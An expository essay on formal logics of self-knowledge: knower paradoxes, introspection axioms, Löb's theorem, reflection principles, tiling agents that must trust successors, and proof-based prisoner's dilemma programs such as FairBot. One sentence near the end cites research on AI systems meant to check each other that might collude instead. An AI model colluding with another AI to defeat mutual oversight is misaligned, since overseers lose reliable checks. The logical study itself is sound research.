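If K attaches only to complete sentences, we can also expand the models directly. We take all the models of T as worlds and, in each one, let K be true of the codes of exactly those regular sentences that are true in every world. This definition isn't circular, because the truth of a regular sentence depends only on what K is true of among sentences with fewer nested Ks. Every model of T then has an expansion in which all seven introspection axioms hold for regular sentences. The expansions also satisfy a complete report of which object-level sentences the robot does and doesn't know.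 So the robot can use a predicate to say that it doesn't know where the striped block is, without learning anything about the block.

However, the restriction removes the main reason for choosing predicates. "I know nothing about the striped block", "Bill knows everything Sue knows" and "I never believe both a sentence and its negation" all apply K to a variable, which the restriction forbids. Bolander points out that every regular sentence has a modal counterpart, so an agent limited to regular sentences could just as well use an operator.

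### Generalizing over some sentences

In 1998, Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus recovered some general statements by adding a predicate P that picks out sentences. Bolander's *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments* uses a simplified version in which ∃x (P(x) ∧ φ) is acceptable for any formula φ, even one that contains Kx. The acceptable formulas are called RPQ formulas, for "regular with propositional quantification". A user can now believe, for example, that a computer system asserts only what it believes, as long as "what" ranges over sentences that satisfy P.

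Montague's and Thomason's axioms are also consistent for RPQ sentences. But the axioms do not require P to be true of anything. If P is empty, every statement of the form ∃x (P(x) ∧ φ) is false, and the RPQ sentences reduce to regular ones. Bolander therefore calls the theorem an almost trivial consequence of the earlier one, although P is not empty in the model that Morreau and Kraus construct.

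An empty P also makes conservativity easy to prove, at least if K attaches only to complete sentences, because we can leave P empty in every old model and add K as we did for regular sentences. But then the agent's general statements don't apply to any sentences. If we add axioms stating that particular sentences satisfy P, we need another proof. Bolander constructs models in which P is true of exactly the regular sentences, so that the agent can generalize about its regular beliefs.

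### Cycles and infinite descent

Bolander's own method uses a graph of which sentences depend on which. Arrows lead from each conjunction to its two parts, from each negation to the sentence it negates, from each generalization to all its instances, and from K⌜φ⌝ to φ. A sentence is self-referential if a path of arrows leads from it back to itself. For instance, a path leads from the knower sentence β to its instance ¬(D(α, β) ∧ Kβ), then to D(α, β) ∧ Kβ, then to Kβ, and back to β.

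Only the arrows from K⌜φ⌝ to φ make such cycles possible. Every other arrow leads to a sentence with fewer connectives, so a path made up only of those must end. An arrow from K⌜φ⌝ to φ can lead to a sentence with more connectives, because K⌜φ⌝ is atomic and φ can have any number of them.

Every path that starts from a regular sentence ends. The number of nested Ks never increases along such a path, and it falls by one at every arrow from K⌜φ⌝ to φ. The path therefore contains only finitely many of these arrows, and it has to end after the last one. If all paths are finite, we can assign truth values starting from the ends of the paths, making K⌜φ⌝ true exactly when φ is. All seven introspection axioms then hold for those sentences.

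Excluding cycles of reference would not be enough to restore consistency. Stephen Yablo described an infinite list of sentences, each of which means that all the later ones are untrue. None of them refers to itself, even indirectly. If one of them were true, all the later ones would be untrue. The next sentence would then be untrue, but it would also be true, because everything after it would be untrue. So every sentence on the list must be untrue. But if they are all untrue, each of them is true, which is also a contradiction.

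Bolander uses a theorem about logic programs to show that truth values can still be assigned when there are infinite paths, provided no path passes through infinitely many negations. The scheme K⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ can therefore cover sentences in which Kx never occurs inside a negation, such as "I know something about love", but not "I know nothing about the striped block", where Kx is negated. Known factivity for the newly covered sentences doesn't follow either, because Kφ → φ is short for ¬(Kφ ∧ ¬φ), which puts φ inside a negation.

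Bolander also shows that the class can't be much larger. Let ψ be the sentence "Some sentence with property F is not known", and suppose that ψ is the only thing with property F. Then ψ is true exactly when it is not known. If K⌜ψ⌝ ↔ ψ is an axiom, ψ is also true exactly when it is known, which is a contradiction.

These results come close to conservativity without reaching it. The proof of the central theorem in Bolander's thesis constructs a single model, which establishes only consistency. In the paper on logic programming, Bolander expands every Herbrand model of the old theory (a model whose objects are the names in the language) to a model of the new one. If the old theory has one such model with the striped block on the floor and another with it elsewhere, the new theory can't prove whether the block is on the floor. In pure arithmetic, however, the numerals are the only names, so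 the natural numbers are essentially the only Herbrand model. The proof therefore shows that any new theorem of arithmetic would be true, but not that there are none.

The expansions also make K⌜φ⌝ true for every true sentence φ that the scheme covers, so we can't use them to show that the robot can safely admit it doesn't know one of these truths.

### A hierarchy of predicates

Another remedy is to replace K with a series of predicates K₁, K₂, K₃, … The axioms for K₁ cover only object-level sentences. Those for K₂ also cover sentences that contain K₁, and so on. Negative introspection becomes ¬K₁φ → K₂¬K₁φ, so an agent that doesn't know φ at the first level knows at the second level that it doesn't. Perlis mentions a similar approach by Konolige, in which the agent records at each level what it could prove at the level below.

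The diagonal lemma still gives a sentence β₁ equivalent to ¬K₁β₁. But β₁ contains K₁, so the axioms for K₁ don't apply to it. The agent can know β₁ at the second level without knowing it at the first.

Unlike regular sentences, sentences in the hierarchy can apply K₁ to a variable. The theory is still conservative, provided that each introspection principle is a scheme with one axiom per sentence. We again take all the models of T as worlds, and let K₁ be true of the codes of object-level sentences that are true in every world. This settles the truth of every sentence that contains K₁ and no higher predicate, including those with K₁x. We can then let K₂ be true of the codes of sentences at this level that are true in every world, and so on.

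One of Perlis's examples shows an advantage of levels. Suppose an agent has only two beliefs, A and B. If it then believes "I have only two beliefs", that is a third belief, which makes it false. In a hierarchy, the agent would believe at the second level that it has only two first-level beliefs, and this would remain true.

The disadvantage is that the agent can never talk about all its beliefs at once. "I know nothing about the striped block" has to mean that the agent knows nothing about the block at a particular level. The belief that it knows nothing is also about the block, but it belongs to a higher level, so the sentence doesn't cover it.

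Levels also cause trouble when agents reason about each other. Suppose Ann believes that everything Bob believes about her is false, and Bob believes the same of Ann's beliefs about him. Each belief would have to be at a higher level than the other to cover it, which is impossible. Perlis thought hierarchies deserved attention but looked for a theory with a single level.

### Assertibility

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, uses a single predicate, A, that applies to all sentences, including those that contain A. It means "is assertible", or has a perfect rational justification. Assertibility is closed under modus ponens, and a generalization is assertible if all its instances are. Weaver also accepts an axiom called capture, φ → Aφ for every sentence φ, on the grounds that anyone who has a proof of φ can recognize it as a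 proof.

Weaver doesn't accept Aφ → φ, the counterpart of factivity. Accepting it would mean assuming that all proofs are sound, including any that use the axiom itself, which Weaver considers circular. The logic is intuitionistic, so "Aφ or not Aφ" is not a law either, although Weaver keeps classical logic for sentences of arithmetic.

Let λ be a sentence equivalent to ¬Aλ. If λ were true, ¬Aλ would be true, but capture would give Aλ, a contradiction. So ¬λ is a theorem. Since λ is equivalent to ¬Aλ, this gives ¬¬Aλ, which implies Aλ in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic. If we added Aλ → λ, then ¬λ would give ¬Aλ, which is equivalent to λ, and the theory would be inconsistent.

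Let S be PA or a stronger theory in the same language, and let S_A be S plus the axioms for assertibility. Weaver points out that we can expand any model of S to a model of S_A by letting A be true of every number, as with Alexander's agent that knows everything. S_A is therefore conservative over S.

S_A does, however, prove that its own consistency is assertible, although by Gödel's theorem it can't prove that it is consistent. One of its axioms is that all its other axioms are assertible. Assertibility passes from line to line of a proof, so S_A proves that all its theorems are assertible. S_A also proves that, for each number n, it can prove "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If n doesn't code such a proof, a calculation confirms this, and if it does, S_A proves everything. S_A therefore proves that each of these sentences is assertible, and that so is their generalization, which states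 that S_A is consistent.

A further rule, release, would let us infer φ from a proof of Aφ. Weaver's earlier systems had this rule, but he left it out of the 2013 system because it complicates the theorem about soundness. Adding it would end conservativity, because we could then infer that S_A is consistent, which S cannot prove. If the axioms of S are true, so is this new theorem. But the rule can turn a consistent theory into an inconsistent one. Weaver considers PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent, but with assertibility added it proves A(0 = 1), and release would then give 0 = 1.

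Assertibility is a poor substitute for what the robot currently knows. In the expansions where A is true of everything, no statement of the form ¬Aφ is true, so S_A never proves that a sentence is not assertible. Capture is a bridge premise for every sentence, so if we added such a statement as an axiom, we could derive a fact about the world from it. For example, from "It is not assertible that the striped block is on the floor" it would follow that the block isn't there.

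*On sequents of Σ formulas* (2017) defines assertibility relative to a particular theory and gives up capture in general. Capture still holds for Σ sentences, which roughly state that something passes a mechanical test, because a search would eventually find it. This version of assertibility is closer to what a robot could know, and EA proves φ → Kφ for the same sentences. Weaver's notion is deliberately broader. According to *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025), no single set of axioms can fully characterize assertibility, because we can always go beyond any given set, for example by affirming its consistency.

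*A Formal System for Reasoning About Assertibility, Truth, and Meaningfulness* (Weaver 2025) adds predicates for truth and meaningfulness, which can apply to sentences that contain them. The equivalence between φ and "φ is true" is assertible if φ is meaningful. The system proves that if the liar sentence is meaningful, then 0 = 1 is assertible. It also proves that the liar sentence is not *not* meaningful. In classical logic, the double negation would cancel and 0 = 1 would be assertible, but intuitionistic logic leaves open whether the liar sentence is meaningful. Weaver proves that the system is consistent, even with the release rule.

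The 2025 system doesn't really test conservativity, because its sentences concern only each other's assertibility, truth and meaningfulness. The only object-level sentences are combinations of 0 = 1, such as "if 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and logic already settles these. The system is therefore conservative if and only if it is consistent.

### "Some of my beliefs are false"

A modest agent can say only that at least one of its beliefs is false, without giving an example. As Perlis points out, once an agent recognizes that a particular belief is false, it no longer holds that belief. The remedies differ in how much of this general doubt they let the agent express.

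| Remedy | Closest sentence the agent can use | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| K as an operator | "I believe φ, and φ is false" | It covers one φ at a time. |
| Axioms for regular sentences only | "Some of my beliefs are false" | The introspection axioms don't cover the sentence. |
| RPQ sentences, with P true of regular sentences | "Some of my regular beliefs are false" | It leaves out beliefs that generalize about beliefs. |
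| Hierarchy | "Some of my first-level beliefs are false" | It leaves out beliefs at higher levels. |
| Weaver's 2025 system | "φ is assertible, and φ is not true" | It covers one φ at a time, because there are no quantifiers. |

In Weaver's 2013 system, if even one assertible sentence φ is false, capture makes ¬φ assertible too, and then 0 = 1 is assertible.

Perlis's own theory allows the agent to generalize about all its beliefs. It defines belief as provability in a fixed theory and knowledge as true belief, and True obeys the weaker scheme. The agent can then state that it believes more than it knows, though it can't say which of its beliefs are false. But the agent loses negative introspection, and if it learns something new, its belief predicate still describes what the old theory could prove.

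With the RPQ restriction or a hierarchy, the observer of the robot with two beliefs no longer learns anything about the striped block. The robot's second belief is now only about the first, so it is true exactly when p is false. Wherever the block is, one belief is true and the other is false, so the observer can't rule out either possibility.

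## Trusting one's own proofs

The remedies for the knower paradox all treat K as a new symbol that gets its meaning from axioms. An agent that knows arithmetic can instead describe its beliefs in the language of arithmetic. Let T be a consistent theory that contains PA and has a mechanical test for its axioms, and suppose the agent believes exactly the theorems of T. The arithmetical formula Prov(x), "the sentence with code x has a proof in T", is then true of exactly the codes of the agent's beliefs, so the agent can define Kx as Prov(x).

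Adding this definition to T yields no new theorems in T's original language. We can expand any model of T to satisfy the definition by making K true of exactly the elements that satisfy Prov. We can also replace K with Prov in any proof that uses K. But we can no longer choose the introspection axioms. Addition and multiplication determine which numbers satisfy Prov, so each introspection axiom is now a claim about numbers that T may or may not prove.

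### Closure and positive introspection

T proves some of these axioms without any help. Logicians summarize the relevant facts in the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions, where Prov(φ) is short for Prov applied to the code of φ:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ).
2. T proves Prov(φ → ψ) → (Prov(φ) → Prov(ψ)).
3. T proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)).

The first condition holds because a proof is a finite list with its own code, checking the list is a calculation, and T can carry out any such calculation. The second condition, closure, holds because we can turn proofs of φ → ψ and φ into a proof of ψ by writing one after the other and adding ψ as the last line, and PA can prove that this always works. The third condition, positive introspection, holds because PA can prove by induction that the checking described under the first condition always succeeds.

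So an agent that reasons in T has closure and positive introspection for free, and it knows logic and arithmetic because T contains Q.

### Why ignorance is harder to prove

Suppose T leaves open where the striped block is, and let φ be On(striped, floor). With a primitive K, we could add ¬Kφ, and even a complete report of the agent's ignorance, without teaching the agent anything about its subject matter, at least when its theory of the world is propositional. With Prov in place of K, the corresponding sentence ¬Prov(φ) is true, but T cannot prove it. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and T can prove this about itself. T therefore proves

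¬Prov(φ) → Con(T),

where Con(T) is the sentence ¬Prov(0 = 1), which means that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T). So there is no sentence at all, not even 0 = 1, of which the agent can prove that it will never prove it.

The theorem follows from the three conditions and a knower sentence for Prov. The diagonal lemma gives such a sentence γ, for which T proves γ ↔ ¬Prov(γ). By the third condition, Prov(γ) implies Prov(Prov(γ)). T also proves γ → ¬Prov(γ), so by the first two conditions Prov(γ) implies Prov(¬Prov(γ)). Therefore, if T proves γ, it proves a contradiction. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves Con(T) → ¬Prov(γ), and hence Con(T) → γ. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove γ, and then Prov(γ) by the first condition. But T would also prove ¬Prov(γ), because γ implies it, so T would be inconsistent.

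The sentence ¬Prov(φ) implies so much because it is a claim about a computer program that goes through all the proofs in T one by one and halts if it finds a proof of φ. Prov(φ) means that the program halts, and ¬Prov(φ) means that it runs forever. If the program halts, T can confirm this by following the run to its end, but no finite part of the run is enough to show that it never halts.

A primitive K isn't defined by a program, so in a given model we can make K false of φ without changing the numbers. We can't do this with Prov, because interpreting addition and multiplication also fixes the interpretation of Prov. Since T doesn't prove Con(T), some models of T contain an object that satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". This object is greater than every ordinary number, so it doesn't code a real proof. In such a model Prov is true of every sentence, so ¬Prov(φ) is false there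 even if T doesn't prove φ.

If we add ¬Prov(φ) to T as an axiom, the new theory proves Con(T), an object-level sentence that T did not prove. This is outer growth, but it concerns only numbers. Suppose T consists of axioms about blocks and axioms of arithmetic, with separate variables and vocabularies. The new axiom is arithmetical, so by the argument from separate vocabularies it proves nothing new about the blocks.

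An agent can prove weaker admissions of ignorance. There are only finitely many proofs of fewer than a million characters, so if none of them proves φ, the agent can prove this in T by checking them all.

### Löb's theorem

The agent might still hope to prove that its proofs are reliable. For the striped block, this would mean proving Prov(φ) → φ, or "If I can prove that the block is on the floor, then it is." Löb's theorem shows that T proves Prov(φ) → φ only if T already proves φ.

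As Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, one can regard Löb's theorem as a restatement of Gödel's second theorem for the theory T + ¬φ. Suppose T proves Prov(φ) → φ. Then T + ¬φ proves ¬Prov(φ), the statement that T does not prove φ. T fails to prove φ exactly when T + ¬φ is consistent, so T + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T + ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

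The robot can thus prove that if it has a proof that the striped block is on the floor, then the block is on the floor, only if it can already prove that the block is on the floor. So a theory that proved Prov(φ) → φ for every φ would prove every sentence and be inconsistent. In *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Halbach (2026) derives the inconsistency directly from the knower sentence, using only the first of the three conditions. His derivation is the short proof of Montague's theorem with Prov in place of K.

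We now go through all seven introspection axioms. We assume that T is sound as well as consistent, so whatever it proves about numbers is true.

| Axiom, with Prov for K | Is it true? | Does T prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of logic and arithmetic | yes | yes |
| Closure under modus ponens | yes | yes |
| Positive introspection | yes | yes |
| No contradictory beliefs | yes | no, since each instance is equivalent to Con(T) |
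| Factivity | yes | only if φ is a theorem |
| Known factivity | only if φ is a theorem | only if φ is a theorem |
| Negative introspection | only if φ is a theorem | only if φ is a theorem |

Negative introspection is false for every sentence the agent can't prove, because the agent also can't prove that the sentence is unprovable. Factivity and the ban on contradictory beliefs, by contrast, are true, but T can't prove them, so someone who trusts T may want to add them.

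### Asserting the soundness of a weaker theory

Let T′ be T plus the axiom Prov(φ) → φ for every sentence φ, where Prov still means provability in T. This scheme is called proof-theoretic reflection. T′ proves Con(T), because one of its axioms is Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Löb's theorem doesn't make T′ inconsistent, because it applies to a theory's claims about its own proofs, and the new axioms are only about proofs in T. If T is sound, all the new axioms are true, so T′ is sound as well. But T′ can't prove its own soundness either.

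Logicians distinguish several strengths of reflection. Con(T) is the weakest, and the scheme above is local reflection. Uniform reflection covers formulas with a free variable, so that for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. The difference matters when T proves every instance of φ(x) but not "for all x, φ(x)", which uniform reflection then gives. Global reflection, "everything T proves is true", is a single sentence, but it requires a truth predicate.

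The robot cannot learn where its blocks are from any of these additions. Any arrangement that its axioms about blocks allow can be combined with the ordinary natural numbers to form a model. All axioms of T are true in this model, so all theorems of T are true in it, and so is every instance of reflection. The additions therefore rule out no arrangement that was possible before. As with admissions of ignorance, the robot learns only about numbers, including what its own proof search will and will not find.

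### Turing's progressions

Someone who accepts T′ for these reasons should presumably accept its consistency too, and so on. In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when this step is repeated. Let T₀ be T, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus Con(Tₙ). *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that, by Gödel's second theorem, each theory is strictly stronger than the one before. We can combine all these theories into one, T_ω, and continue with T_ω₊₁, which is T_ω plus Con(T_ω). The subscripts are ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. Turing also considered progressions in which each step adds local reflection.

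Turing hoped to classify theorems by depth, according to how many steps it takes to prove them. But if a true sentence has the form "every number passes this mechanical test", as Fermat's last theorem does, then some version of the progression proves it at stage ω + 1. Turing wrote that "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value" (quoted in Beklemishev and Pakhomov, 2024, *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*).

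However, Con(T) depends on how we describe the axioms of T. Let π be the true sentence that every number has property P. Suppose we describe a theory whose axioms are those of PA, plus the sentence "0 = 1 and n = n" for each number n that lacks P. No number lacks P, so this is an odd description of PA. But PA plus the consistency statement based on this description proves π, because if any number lacked P, the theory would have an axiom that implies 0 = 1. In Turing's proof, π is similarly built into the notation for ω, which determines how the progression lists its theories.

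So the agent hasn't found an easy way to settle open problems. It is entitled to the consistency statement only if it knows that the description fits a theory it trusts, and to know that, it would already have to know π.

In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved a stronger completeness theorem. If each step adds uniform reflection, then every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage of some progression. He also refuted Turing's conjecture that local reflection would be enough. Pakhomov and colleagues give sharp bounds on the number of steps. For sentences with 2n + 1 alternating blocks of quantifiers, beginning with "for all", progressions of length ωⁿ + 1 are enough. They regard the existence of such a bound as a negative result, since it means the number of steps doesn't measure a sentence's strength. No single progression that a program can generate proves all the truths of arithmetic.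 Feferman did find paths through the ordinal notations along which reflection proves them all, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) adds that such paths are far too complex to define in any usable way. Feferman, too, thought the epistemic significance of these theorems was limited.

Progressions do measure strength if we use only the notations mathematicians find natural, such as Cantor's notation for the ordinals up to ε₀ (the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on). Beklemishev and Pakhomov point out that nobody has a general definition of "natural". They tried to define it using orderings that very simple machines can recognize, but concluded that this did not work.

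### Whether the agent was already committed to these truths

Con(T) is not a theorem of T, so by the definition of conservativity it is new. But it seems odd to accept T and doubt its consistency. According to the implicit commitment thesis, which Walter Dean named and criticized, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements that the axioms don't prove. On this view, reflection only brings out what the agent had accepted all along. *Reflecting on believability* distinguishes two readings of "committed", on which the agent either ought to accept the further statements or is merely entitled to.

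In *A theory of implicit commitment*, Łełyk and Nicolai (2022) derive uniform reflection from two modest principles about commitment. The first, invariance, applies when a simple procedure turns every proof in theory A into a proof of the same sentence in theory B. Accepting B then commits one to everything that accepting A does. The second, which they call reflection, is that if a very weak theory of syntax proves that, for every n, φ(n) is an axiom of a theory, then accepting that theory commits one to "for all x, φ(x)". Their follow-up, *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), summarizes the argument.

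These principles lead to consistency as follows. Let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves each of these sentences separately, for the same reason as Weaver's theory did, and the weak theory of syntax can show this. Let T* be T with all the sentences φ(n) as extra axioms. Since T proves each of them, a simple procedure turns proofs in T* into proofs in T. By invariance, anyone who accepts T therefore has all the commitments of someone who accepts T*. By the second principle, these include "for all x, φ(x)", which is Con(T). Replacing φ(n) with "if n codes a proof of ψ, then ψ" gives reflection for ψ.

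Neither principle is enough on its own. Invariance holds if one is committed to nothing beyond the theorems of T. For theories like PA, whose axioms come from finitely many schemes, the second principle adds only what a conservative extension already proves. A skeptic can object to combining them, since the agent accepts each axiom φ(n) of T* only because T proves it, and generalizing over all of them means trusting infinitely many proofs in T that nobody has looked at. That trust may be reasonable, but it is close to what the argument was meant to establish.

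Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) argues from certainty instead. If an agent had a mathematical reason to doubt Prov(φ) → φ but none to doubt the axioms of T, there would have to be a plausible scenario in which φ follows from the axioms but is false. At least one axiom would also be false in that scenario, which contradicts the assumption that the agent has no reason to doubt the axioms. Brauer's example is Q, whose axioms nobody seriously doubts. The argument requires that the agent recognize Prov as a description of the theory it accepts, which rules out odd descriptions like the one that contained π.

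Dean objected to the thesis on the grounds that some people have principled reasons to stop at a particular theory. A finitist, as William Tait understands the position, accepts nothing stronger than a certain weak arithmetic. According to Daniel Isaacson, PA contains exactly the truths we can recognize from our grasp of the natural numbers, and proving anything beyond it requires further concepts. If such positions are coherent, accepting a theory doesn't by itself commit one to its consistency. Brauer replies that the finitist can't recognize a description of the whole theory as a description of what he or she accepts, but concedes that Isaacson's view refutes the fully general thesis. *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* takes a middle position, on which accepting a theory brings with it a fixed set of minimal soundness requirements that these foundational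 views can accommodate. It treats stronger reflection principles as compatible with the views but optional.

Other critics go further. Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, examines several arguments for the thesis and finds them all inadequate. Heck suggests that a soundness proof explains why reflection is true without having to justify it. Halbach suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion." In Halbach's view, we quickly assume that a theory we accept describes some structure, or we assume a notion of truth for it. We then construct an informal soundness proof, forget the extra assumptions, and think the result was implicit in the theory.

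Halbach also worries that reflection can lead to a contradiction. One example, which Weaver also considered, is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory contradicts its own consistency statement, but Halbach calls the example silly because nobody would accept such a theory. A more respectable example is a theory of truth that proves no new arithmetic but becomes inconsistent if one reflects on it often enough. If the thesis held for that theory, accepting it would commit one to every statement, even though the theory itself is harmless.

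Halbach's diagnosis fits the robot well. If "already knows" covers only stored sentences and their consequences, the robot does not already know Con(T). To get Con(T), it needs a reason to think that its axioms are true, which is an additional belief about itself.

### Trusting a successor

The same problem comes up when an agent decides whether to build or become another agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents take an action only if they can prove that it achieves their goal. Suppose such an agent reasons in T and is considering building a successor with the same goal and rule. It would like to approve any design similar to its own, so that generations of agents could repeat the pattern like tiles.

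There would be little point in building a successor if the agent could foresee everything it will do. The agent knows only that the successor will take some action b after proving in T that b achieves the goal. To conclude that b will achieve the goal, the agent needs an instance of reflection, the statement that if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b does. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if it already proves that b achieves the goal. The agent can therefore approve actions it has checked itself, but not its successor's judgment in general. Since the successor may be the same agent tomorrow, the agent can't endorse its own future reasoning either. *seeking collaborators*, a later proposal for research on tiling agents, describes the broader question as when one intelligence can trust another.

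An agent that reasons in a stronger theory can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker one. If Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus reflection for Tₙ, an agent that uses T₁₀₀ can build one that uses T₉₉, which can build one that uses T₉₈. But each agent's theory is weaker than its predecessor's, and the hundred-and-first agent, which uses T₀, can't approve any successor of this kind.

One way round this uses an infinite sequence of theories, each with axioms stating that the next is sound, so that the agents never run out of theories. Such a sequence is inconsistent without some safeguard, and the proposed one adds a condition about ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let each Tₙ be PA plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC and Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". For any particular n, a calculation confirms the condition about ZFC, so an agent with Tₙ can trust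 one with Tₙ₊₁. If ZFC is consistent, so are all these theories.

Unfortunately, every Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Call this claim χ, and suppose PA proves it. Then each Tₙ also proves χ, and so proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves ZFC inconsistent. Tₙ also proves that if n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is sound, and so ZFC is inconsistent. If n does code one, ZFC is inconsistent anyway. So every Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which is χ. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves χ, then χ", and by Löb's theorem it proves χ. By trusting each other, the agents have gained a new theorem of arithmetic, that ZFC is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false.

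Benja Fallenstein proposed another solution, which keeps a single theory and adds a name κ for an unspecified natural number. The new axioms are that if κ is greater than zero and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. The agent acts if it can prove that its plan will work for κ steps. When its successor proves the same about its own plan, the agent can conclude that the successor's plan will work for κ − 1 steps, which together with the agent's own first step makes κ. The theory is sound whatever κ is. It is also conservative over PA, since in any model of PA we can let κ be zero, which makes the new axioms trivially true. So these agents can trust successors like themselves without learning anything new about numbers. However, their guarantees cover only κ steps, and the theory does not rule out that κ is zero.

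Weaver's assertibility predicate suggests a third approach. An agent whose theory has this predicate can prove that its successor's conclusions are assertible, but it must be willing to act on assertibility alone. Other researchers have replaced proof with probability.

An agent can check a particular proof, such as one its successor submits, and adopt the conclusion. Löb's theorem restricts only the agent's trust in proofs it hasn't seen.

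### Programs that prove each other's cooperation

Löb's theorem can help agents trust each other in the prisoner's dilemma when the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Critch (2016) uses in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

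A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a copy whose code has an added comment. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so it can't be exploited.

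Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both to find no proof and defect. Critch has asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and all of them got it wrong at first. Let A be the sentence that the first program cooperates and B the sentence that the second does. PA proves Prov(A) → B and Prov(B) → A from the programs' code. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them, so by these implications both are true. PA therefore proves Prov(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

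The two programs can be written in different programming languages and can even search for proofs in theories that contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues mention one program that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and another that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These two still cooperate, because the proof needs only PA.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which it could have exploited. To avoid this, a variant called PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot would defect against that program, but only because PA doesn't prove that the program cooperates, and PA can't prove that a statement is unprovable in PA. PrudentBot therefore has to look for this second proof in PA plus Con(PA), which lets it cooperate with FairBot and with itself.

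FairBot as described isn't a real program, because no program can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, searches only proofs of fewer than k characters. This requires a new form of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If PA proves that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then PA proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

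Proof length matters because PA can prove, for any fixed k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of fewer than k characters. PA can do this by checking every such proof, but the check may take far more than k characters, and the program would stop searching before then. Critch's proof system writes numbers in binary, so the numeral for k takes only about log k characters. A proof about a search of length k can therefore be much shorter than k characters, and for large enough k the search finds it. Two copies of FairBotₖ then cooperate, but they defect if k is too small for any relevant proof.

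Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since formalized proof-based games of this kind in the proof checker Lean, including this program under another name, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They are interested in AI systems that are meant to check each other but might collude instead. In their experiments, the more information the programs had about each other, the more they cooperated.

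The programs do whatever a proof would make them do, whether or not the outcome is desirable. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the crucial premise is that if a proof of cooperation exists, the program finds it and cooperates. This has the form Kp → p, like the example of the patients who recover because they believe they will. If we swap the two actions, so that each program defects if it can prove that the other will defect and cooperates otherwise, two large copies defect by the same theorem.

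But the patients could also have no opinion about their recovery, so Moore's logic gives Kp → p two expansions. Barasz and colleagues observe that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent for the FairBots too. The FairBots can't both defect, however, because their beliefs are the theorems of PA, and by Löb's theorem, if PA proves Prov(p) → p, it also proves p. PA proves that the programs cooperate whether or not anyone runs them, so a mathematician who finds the proof has made a discovery, and no axiom about belief has added anything to PA.

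When FairBot finds the proof, it learns what its opponent will do, and the proof causes FairBot itself to cooperate. FairBot's search doesn't cause the opponent's action, since the opponent runs its own search and cooperates because it can predict FairBot's cooperation from the code before FairBot has acted. FairBot learns about the opponent from the opponent's source code, which supplies the bridge premise Prov(A) → B ("If I provably cooperate, so will the other program"), and it could not have obtained that premise by examining itself.

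## The truth predicate as a test case

Suppose the robot's beliefs about its subject matter were complete and correct. K would then be true of exactly the true object-level sentences, so we can write it as True. This is the strongest possible reading of K and the one logicians know most about, partly because philosophers disagree about whether a theory of truth should be conservative. Most results concern PA, so the object-level sentences here are those of arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, the scheme True(φ) ↔ φ can't hold for every sentence that contains True, so we begin with theories in which True applies only to object-level sentences.

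### One axiom per sentence

The simplest theory adds to PA the Tarski biconditionals, which are the axioms True(φ) ↔ φ for every object-level sentence φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), this theory is conservative over PA, even if the induction scheme is extended to formulas containing True.

Any proof in the theory uses only finitely many biconditionals, say those for φ₁ to φₙ. We can replace True(x) throughout the proof with the formula "x codes φ₁ and φ₁, or … or x codes φₙ and φₙ". PA can prove each of these biconditionals after the replacement. An induction axiom about True becomes one about an arithmetical formula, which PA already has. The result is therefore a proof in PA, and if its last line was an object-level sentence, that line hasn't changed.

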